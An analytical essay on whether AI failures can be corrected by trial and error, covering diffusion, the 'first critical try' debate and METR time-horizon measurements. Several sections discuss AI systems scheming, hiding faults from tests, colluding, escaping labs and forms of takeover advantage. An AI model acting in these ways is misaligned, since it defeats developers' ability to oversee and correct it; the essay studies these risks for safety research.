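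The surveys so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on companies. But a survey of an American factory town in 1910 would also have found little effect from electricity, shortly before that effect surged, so slow effects now are weak evidence about the next ten years. The surveys also rely on what people report, which may miss AI that employees use without their managers' knowledge or without realising that a familiar program now contains it.

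### Whether AI could spread faster than earlier technologies

Electricity could spread only as power stations and cables were built, but AI can reach most people over an internet connection they already have. This is the most obvious reason to doubt the comparison, and the short adoption lags for recent digital technologies support it. Epic's sepsis tool also spread easily because hospitals already had Epic's records software.

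Narayanan and Kapoor argue that access to a technology is only the first step in its spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Users first had to learn that these models existed and when to choose them.

The end of that story supports the other side, though. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the type of model automatically. OpenAI removed the obstacle for all its users with one release, whereas nobody could convert every factory to unit drive overnight. A developer may be able to remove a barrier suddenly if it is only an inconvenience, but an update will not help much if the barrier is the layout of an organisation or the wording of a law.

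Individuals also have less to reorganise than companies. The guide acknowledges that AI companions, and the harm flattering chatbots did to some people, surprised most observers. Those products spread among the public without institutions having to adapt first.

AI might also do the work needed to adopt it. Electric factories spread slowly partly because few people knew how to design them and abandoning old plants was expensive. AI agents could supply expertise cheaply by studying how a firm works, writing the software it needs and training its staff. A new company built around AI would have no old methods to abandon. If Britain could catch up within about a decade by copying the United States, firms with the same AI adviser might copy one another much faster.

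How much this would help depends on the share of the delay that AI can shorten. Suppose a hospital system needs ten years to adopt a new technology: six for planning, programming and training, and four for trials and legal approval. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the total would fall to 4.6 years. Doing it a thousand times as fast would save only about another seven months, because the four years of trials and approval would remain.

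Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same reasoning when they reply that recursive self-improvement would not remove the main bottlenecks. A better-designed AI system would still need permission to run a hospital. In the guide they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". The words in brackets make the forecast partly a recommendation. People could reduce the four years in the example by shortening trials, waiving approvals or installing a tool without testing it, and a company that fears its competitors has a reason to do so.

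### Harm that needs no diffusion

Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would give no protection against a disaster that an AI system caused from inside the laboratory that built it. Some people fear that a system could do this, for example by escaping its developers' control or by secretly influencing the design of its successors. The physicists at Trinity had a similar worry, that a single device might ignite the atmosphere before anyone had adopted the technology.

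This objection challenges a central claim of the guide, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. The claim is easier to defend if deployment includes a laboratory's own use of its models. But then the first deployment can come before any public release and involve important work. AI developers also have fewer barriers to adoption than most organisations, because they know the technology, can change their procedures quickly, and do a lot of programming. The Census figures fit this, since computing and publishing firms are more than twice as likely as the average business to use AI.

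Narayanan and Kapoor answer this danger differently. They consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent or impossible, and they think people can control advanced AI even if its goals do not fully match theirs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls the idea that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. These two views are consistent. The guide notes that its economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept either without the other. Low figures in an adoption survey are therefore not evidence that a laboratory can control its most capable system.

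*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and the decisive events happen inside one company before most of the economy has changed. The disagreement about laboratories also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor have found it hard to debate its authors, although the two groups planned a joint statement of what they agree on. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look much as it did in 2025. Both groups could be right about most offices and factories until shortly before a disaster.

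Even for harms that do need wide use, slow diffusion can delay correction, because remedies have to spread too. It gives people more time to notice and diagnose a fault, but it can lengthen the last step of the correction cycle, in which the fix reaches everyone who needs it. An organisation that takes years to adopt a new system may take years to replace a faulty one. The guide mentions that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernising it have become obvious.

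Of the three questions at the start, diffusion studies mainly answer how quickly AI will come into use. They suggest that adoption will take years to decades where people must reorganise their work or change the law to benefit from AI, and much less time where it arrives as an update to software they already have. They give no evidence on whether capabilities will advance in jumps. They give some reason to expect that failures will be survivable, visible and early enough to correct where the harm grows with the number of users, but none where the first failure happens inside a laboratory.

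## Arguments that some failures could not be corrected

Some writers argue that advanced AI could cause a disaster that leaves nobody to study it, or leaves the survivors too powerless to use what they learn. Others warn that people may not notice what is wrong with an AI system even when they have plenty of time to correct it. Nobody has observed an irreversible AI disaster, so these arguments rely mainly on reasoning and analogy.

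### Risks that allow no second attempt

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

He argued that people are badly prepared for existential risks because they learned to manage danger by trial and error. Wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics have killed people many times, and each time the survivors could change their habits. Humanity could recover even from the Black Death and the two world wars. After an existential disaster there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people would have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it.

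Bostrom doubted that people could rely on existing institutions to prevent failures that could not be corrected. People find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster that nobody has ever seen. Markets may also supply too little protection, because everyone benefits when somebody else reduces the risk.

Nick Bostrom counted the first atomic explosion as the first existential risk that people created, even though it later turned out that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. He reasoned that people have to act on the probabilities they can estimate at the time. His list of future risks included a superintelligent AI with badly chosen goals. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

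The core of this argument is true by definition, since nobody would be left to learn from an error that killed everyone. This does not establish that an error involving AI could do so, or how likely that is. People could also still learn from smaller errors. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help people estimate the danger from a large one, though he thought most serious existential risks had no such precedent. Later writers disagree mainly about whether people can learn enough about stronger AI systems from weaker ones.

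### The first critical try

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Yudkowsky restated his argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Put together, the two versions run roughly as follows:

1. At some point developers will run an AI system, or a group of systems, able to defeat humanity if it tried.
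2. If it does try, it wins, and nobody can go back and correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore test safely only on systems too weak to win.
4. A system able to win differs from those weaker systems in ways that matter. It has options that they lacked, and it can recognise them.
5. So whatever makes the strong system safe has to come from lessons learned without it, mostly on weaker systems, and has to work the first time.

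Yudkowsky adds that developers are not on course to learn those lessons in time. He does not think the problem is impossible. He wrote in 2022 that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

Anyone who accepts that such a system will exist and would win can hardly reject the conclusion. How worrying the conclusion is depends on how much strong systems differ from weak ones. Yudkowsky expects a large difference mainly because some faults may appear only in capable systems. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can behave well in order to deceive its developers. He guessed that if this problem arises about midway in the order in which alignment problems appear, around half of them will first appear after it. He acknowledged that he had no data to support this guess.

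Developers could try to provoke the later faults early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if they predicted all the dangerous ones, reproduced them realistically and found fixes that still worked on the stronger system.

In 2026 he used the fall of France to answer people who expect gradual progress to solve the problem. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. French commanders expected the Germans to need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France fell. The war consisted of many battles, and France could have survived losing some of them. The German units also arrived one after another, but the French could not build a better line between the arrival of the first division and the next.

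Readers of the essay corrected some of its history, noting that one purpose of the forts was to push any attack north into the Low Countries. More importantly, one reader pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded. Having a single attempt does not make failure likely unless the task is also hard.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2022 version that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He expects people to learn a great deal through ordinary research and development.

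Yudkowsky says he never denied that people could learn from weaker AI systems, but he questions whether they will learn enough. NASA lost Mars Observer even though it had learned much from earlier probes. A commenter on his 2026 essay compared the dispute to telling an artist that paintings bring in money when she has asked whether she will sell enough of them to cover the rent.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that this leaves a disagreement about how much of what people learn on weak systems will hold for strong ones. He found nothing in the essay that could settle it.

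Sam Marks, whose criticism of Yudkowsky the commenters were debating, described his own view in similar terms. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. People can lower that probability substantially by preparing with less capable AIs, which includes studying them, using them for safety research and strengthening society's defences. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. The process repeats until a catastrophe occurs or people can hand the job to AIs that will manage it properly from then on.

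This frames the problem better than a single yes-or-no question does, because it shows what people can change. But Marks gives no figures, and Yudkowsky could accept his framework and still disagree enormously with him about the probabilities.

### When a critical try is alarming

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the meaning of the phrase "first critical try." He calls an attempt critical if it relies on an assumption and would fail unacceptably if that assumption were false. By this definition, sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely.

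Every existential risk involves a critical try, meaning one that cannot be repeated if it fails. That alone is no cause for alarm, because the danger also depends on how likely the failure is. Suppose scientists plan a small experiment near a supervolcano. If they somehow set off an eruption that killed all of humanity, they could not try again. But if they have good evidence that the experiment cannot do this, they have little reason to cancel it.

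People sometimes succeed at complicated tasks on the first attempt by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake, as with the Moon landing. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice may not teach people enough. That is separate from the claim that one attempt will be critical, and it needs its own evidence.

He also points out that people can survive a critical try without having solved the problem they feared. Developers might be unsure whether a new system is "scheming", which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. Perhaps their training method never produces schemers, in which case the system is safe even if they don't know how to prevent scheming. Releasing it would still be a terrible gamble if they thought there was a 10 percent chance of disaster.

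Carlsmith connects the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, the position of an AI, or a group of AIs, that could disempower humanity if it tried. Until AIs reach that position, people are safe from a takeover because no AI could carry one out. After that, they depend on the AIs not choosing to. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

| Form | Example | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
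| Unilateral: one AI could take over without help from others | An AI copies and improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it | Perhaps, and they should try |
| Coordination: a group could take over by working together, and is able to do so | The AIs guarding computer networks join the AI they are meant to restrain | Harder, because people may need some AIs to control others |
| Short-term correlation: many AIs could disempower humanity by seeking power at about the same time, without any agreement | A war gives many AIs an opportunity, and each seizes what it can | Harder still, because cutting off communication is not enough |
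| Long-term correlation: the same, but over a longer period | One AI escapes from a laboratory, and an unrelated one escapes in another country six months later | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to deal with each escape |

Carlsmith would try to prevent any one AI from gaining a unilateral advantage by keeping power widely spread and improving defensive technology, so that the rest of the world stays stronger than that AI. But the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent AI. Relying on AIs for defence makes people more vulnerable to a group of AIs, even as it reduces the threat from a single one. Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to depend on AIs in this way if AI development continues unabated.

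Uncorrectable failures are not certain. Ordinary software, tools whose workings humans can verify, or AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own could provide some protection. People could also deny AIs the private channels they would need to plan together. Carlsmith expects this to work better against slightly superhuman systems than against far more capable ones, which may interact in ways humans cannot follow.

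The two correlated forms require no plan. One AI's visible attempt to seize power might prompt other AIs to act, either because the disorder gives them a better chance or because they want a share of the gains. Carlsmith thinks events that change many AIs' incentives at once are more worrying than the possibility that all AIs happen to act at the same moment.

These distinctions matter for trial and error because people can still correct a failed attempt by one AI if the others remain under control. They also make it harder to say when the first critical try occurs. Developers may release a series of systems, each a little more likely to win than the last, without knowing which one was the first critical try. Surviving that try would not end the danger, because a stronger system might follow.

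A reader of Carlsmith's analysis objected that people could lose meaningful control before any AI or group of AIs gained such an advantage. They might start a process that they could in principle stop but would not, because competition rewarded whoever gave AI more authority. The objection is reasonable, since a fault people choose to tolerate can last as long as one they cannot fix, as the history of leaded petrol suggests.

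### Faults that go unnoticed at any speed

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth reasons that humanity will probably survive if people can see AI's problems and fix them in turn, so what matters is how that process could break down. His argument requires neither a sudden leap in ability nor a deceptive AI.

Wentworth thinks the most basic danger is training that hides faults instead of removing them. He compares this to a software executive's dashboard that hides problems without fixing them. One objection is that real organisations constantly hide problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century abilities.

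People may also fail to ask the right question. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a simple fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread online. Nobody thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The AI would have said yes, but it had no reason to bring up the risk unasked. Further tests of the generator as a power source would not have revealed the danger.

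An AI adviser might suggest better questions, but people would still have to judge its advice. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder by running water through a heap of dung and mixing the product with coal and brimstone. This looks like a ritual to the lord. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, while another says the ceremony lets his enemy see distant places and spot holes in his defences. The lord does not know enough to tell which is right. He could test the claims by making some powder, but he would be handling explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

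Hiring human experts does not solve the problem, because non-experts have trouble judging whom to hire. Someone who knows little about software, for example, cannot easily tell a good engineer from a bad one, and so may not realise they have chosen badly.

Harm can also appear too late for a test to catch, as with leaded petrol, or the goal may be impossible to measure. Wentworth illustrates the second problem with an example from Christiano. An AI trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, but no quick test can show whether an AI has helped Bob decide if Alice would help create the society he wants. Because persuasion is easier to measure, trial and error will tend to improve it even if Bob needed help thinking.

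These stories illustrate how correction could fail, but not how often it would. Some of the dangers are also easier to anticipate than Wentworth suggests. Governments already check nuclear technology for military uses, so somebody would probably ask whether a fusion generator could become a weapon. The medieval lord's problem is more serious, because asking questions helps him little if he cannot judge the answers.

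Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether such problems make success impossible or only unlikely. He imagines an AI called Yunna, a character from his novel *Red Heart*, that works like a team of a thousand very clever people. Its developers control how many copies run, how fast they run and what information they get. The developers can also read its reasoning in plain language. Specialists study its inner workings, and others set traps to catch bad behaviour.

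The developers have trained Yunna to be "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown, and to report any sign of scheming. But their training examples contain mistakes, so it is only roughly corrigible. Harms asks whether they could improve it from there, step by step.

He considers three dangers. He estimates a 25 percent chance that a sudden gain in ability brings disaster, 50 percent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility means and how to measure it. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

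0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms considers the attempt reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail. His figures are rough intuitions, and the dangers may not be independent, since a team that is good at catching deception may also be good at noticing its own confusion. But even if the dangers overlapped completely, the chance of success would be at most 30 percent by his figures, because that is his estimate for avoiding confusion alone.

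Wentworth replied that training can reward Yunna for reports that look like an honest search for its own faults, but cannot directly reward the search itself. Current models, like people, sometimes settle on an answer and then make up an explanation of how they reached it.

Harms compared the problem to finding out whether a student understands algebra. The student might be cheating or picking up hints from the teacher's face, but the teacher can check for hidden devices, leave the room and set harder questions, and each test passed is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks this rarely works for things that people cannot observe directly. He argues that people misunderstand the connection between the test and what they care about so badly that the result is as likely to mislead them as to help, and that they should ignore it.

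That seems too strong as a general rule. The first fatigue test of the Comet airliner's cabin misled its makers, but a more realistic one found the fault. AI developers face an additional difficulty, however, because a capable system may recognise that it is being tested.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a type of AI has 20 independent faults. Each trial of a weaker system has a 30 percent chance of revealing any given fault, and developers fix every fault they find. The chance that one fault escapes n trials is 0.7^n, so the chance of finding all 20 is

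(1 − 0.7^n)^20

The chance of finding everything is 0.56 after ten trials but only 0.03 after five, so halving the number of trials reduces the chance by far more than half.

Now suppose that 19 of the faults are as before, but the last one shows only faintly in weaker systems, so that each trial has just a 3 percent chance of revealing it. Or suppose that the last fault appears only in the critical system. The chance of finding all 20 before the critical try is then:

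| Trials | All 20 show equally | One shows only faintly | One appears only in the critical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 100 | more than 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 |

If every fault shows up clearly in trials, slowing AI development to allow twenty trials instead of five almost solves the problem. If a fault shows only faintly, people need many more trials or a more sensitive test. If a fault does not show at all, more trials of the same kind will not reveal it, and people would have to find it by theory, as the Trinity physicists tried to do, or by examining how the AI works inside.

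Yudkowsky and his critics could all accept this arithmetic. They disagree about which column describes AI, that is, how far lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects several serious faults to appear late, while Christiano and Marks expect people to learn much more in advance.

The calculation also treats every missed fault as a failure, though many would be harmless. If each missed fault instead had a 10 percent chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, the total risk after ten trials would be about 5 percent when all the faults are equally likely to show up, and 15 percent when one appears only in the critical system. Those risks are still far too high to accept willingly, but well short of certainty. The result therefore depends on both how many faults people find and how much error a powerful AI can contain and still be safe.

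### How far lessons might transfer

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow AI researcher, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they compare testing an AI to deciding whether to make a colleague called Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of your town, but he would know that the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

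Developers could instead test a weak AI by tricking it into believing that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI gullible enough to fall for the trick. An AI that has built its own weapon or escape route and understands it in detail is in a different position from one that has only been told it has one.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects this sharp line between before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. His version of the story has many Bobs. One does an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one may govern a real town and then a province. Disaster could come without warning only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other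 tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. He thinks that if alignment fails, people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

Yudkowsky answered that even continuous progress leads from failures people can study to failures that kill them, so at some point lessons from the survivable failures have to work for the lethal ones. Barak agreed that widely used AIs could eventually cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once, but he expects intermediate failures to show which methods keep working as systems grow.

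A commenter on Barak's review described how a smooth rise in ability could still end in a sudden attack. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when it believes that chance has reached 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days, then attacks on day 23. If developers could make it overestimate its chances by five points, they would provoke an attempt on day 18, with an 18 percent chance of success. If the AI would wait for 99 percent, the same deception would provoke an attempt with a 94 percent chance of success. Provoking an attempt this way is safe only if developers can mislead the AI by a wide margin, and they would not know its threshold in advance.

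Barak objected that this assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. With many copies, and several companies releasing similar systems, he thought some would probably give themselves away. Greenblatt was less confident. He described a case in which AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their scheming, but only much more capable AIs could take over. The AIs also share enough aims to wait for one another. Researchers could then catch and study only the less capable schemers, which might differ from the rest because they were bad at hiding. Barak accepted that scheming and collusion are among the hardest problems to study, but expected useful results from studying current and future models.

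Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of physics to show how a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions in many fields, but engineers who relied on it to send cargo to another star at close to the speed of light would fail. One of the few warnings beforehand was a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any regulator would have stopped the launch because of it. The example also partly supports the other side, because astronomers noticed the discrepancy decades before Einstein explained it. Like the fault in the middle column of the illustration, the fault in Newton's theory showed faintly in safe conditions.

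People might not take such faint signs seriously. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect people to get used to AI escape attempts, because each would be only slightly more competent than the last and none would seem like news.

Carlsmith returned to the problem of transfer in 2025. Developers have to ensure that an AI behaves well when it has a real chance to do catastrophic harm, using evidence only from situations where it does not. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, identifies five things that make this harder:

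- Developers may be unable to tell whether an AI's behaviour is good, for example when its work is too complex to check.
- They may see bad behaviour and not know how to train it away.
- They cannot reproduce some situations, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer.
- The AI may be working against the tests.
- They do not understand how it thinks.

These difficulties can reinforce one another. For instance, as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes dangerous in more situations, so developers can safely test it in fewer. An AI that was extremely good at manipulating people might be unsafe even to talk to.

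Carlsmith also sees advantages that earlier engineers and psychologists lacked. Researchers can quickly test an AI in an enormous number of situations, changing one detail at a time, and repeat the tests whenever they alter its training. Nobody can study a person this way, yet Carlsmith is confident that his best friend, who has never had the chance to kill him, would not take it. An AI also needs to behave safely only in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. If one powerful system proves safe, that is some evidence that the method works, and the system can help people prepare for the next.

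How much error an AI can safely contain depends partly on what its developers want it to do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals with enormous power could ruin the world even if those goals were only slightly wrong. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such AIs could be safe even with rather strange motives. Similarly, image-recognition systems make some mistakes that no human would, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, still called it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people.

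The comparison with image recognition suggests that ordinary mistakes can be corrected, but it offers less reassurance about rare, catastrophic ones. Someone who notices a wrongly labelled photograph can correct it, and the system has no goals that hiding its errors would serve.

Barak makes the testable prediction that, if alignment is failing, the harm from AI accidents will grow roughly exponentially, as AI's abilities have, long before anything irreversible happens. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most dangerous faults may give no clear warning. Worsening accidents would therefore support Barak's view that warnings come first, but they would also suggest that alignment is failing. An absence of accidents would be harder to interpret, because developers might have removed the faults or their systems might have become better at hiding them.

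## Measurements: how fast AI is improving

The sooner a stronger AI system replaces a weaker one, the less time developers have to learn from the weaker one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the pace of improvement using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR's latest figures show time horizons doubling about twice as fast as they did on average between 2019 and early 2025.

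### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
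3. The AI model gets a set of software tools and attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it earned its score by cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.
5. Researchers plot the horizons of many models against their release dates and calculate the doubling time.

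The curve in the fourth step has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks. Anyone who needs an AI to succeed four times out of five should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

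A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so METR compares a horizon to what a new employee or a freelancer could do, rather than someone who knows the work well.

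### The trend since 2019

METR has revised its tasks and its estimates twice:

| Published | Doubling time | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months | About 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | About 7 months since 2019, 4.3 since 2023, 2.9 since 2024 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

The first row comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the second from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 than before. It is less clear whether it sped up again during 2026, because a doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 2.9 months that METR had already estimated for models since 2024.

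The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of improvement. For the January revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed many of the old ones. Its estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

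Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 hours. In March METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices because models could solve nearly all of its tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent. By May METR was warning that the old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder ones.

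The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the growth rate too.

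But a tenfold increase in the horizon is not always the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from the scale used to measure it, but the scale cannot explain the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours.

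METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It has not fitted an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so we cannot tell from the data when, or whether, growth will level off.

### Whether any model has broken from the trend

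No AI model has come close to a ten-year jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for. The best candidate for a smaller jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic revealed in spring 2026. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one number, and its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it (5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years). Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released afterwards, was close to the earlier trend.

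Tests of later models have not settled whether this was a single step. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it roughly on trend, though the tasks were too easy to reveal the upper limit of its abilities. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers.

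A one-time jump in AI capability matters less in the long run than a lasting increase in the rate of progress, but the two could be confused. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise the usual rate of progress. Scores from unreleased models fill in the gaps and suggest a lasting increase instead. The public may therefore learn of a change in pace months after a company does.

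A forecaster who expected no jump would have done fairly well in 2026. Early that year Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by December. She extended the trend from about five hours and added a little in case growth had sped up. She soon wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her first forecast, although it had changed its tasks by then.

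### Checkable tasks and real work

When answers can be checked, developers can train models on an enormous scale with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 test, which gives models no outside tools, although there was little earlier data for comparison.

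Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that call for judgment. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap may not be permanent.

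Other tests found a similar weakness. In METR's evaluation, Mythos 5 prioritised information poorly on an open-ended research task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the CRUX tests that Kapoor and Narayanan use as evidence, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so the rejections do not show how far the agents fell short.

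The gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

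METR would not find a gap of that size surprising, because it expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about 18 months. Naam's more serious challenge is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months is a short period, and some of the tasks staff gave to AI may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But if the pattern continues, METR's trend greatly overstates how quickly AI is improving at ordinary research.

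An AI that cannot do research alone can still make researchers faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one well-defined task, and most of a researcher's work is less clearly defined.

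### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI is speeding up AI development as a whole. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free access to its models.

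METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates behind this vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in Anthropic's combined test score | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
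| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.
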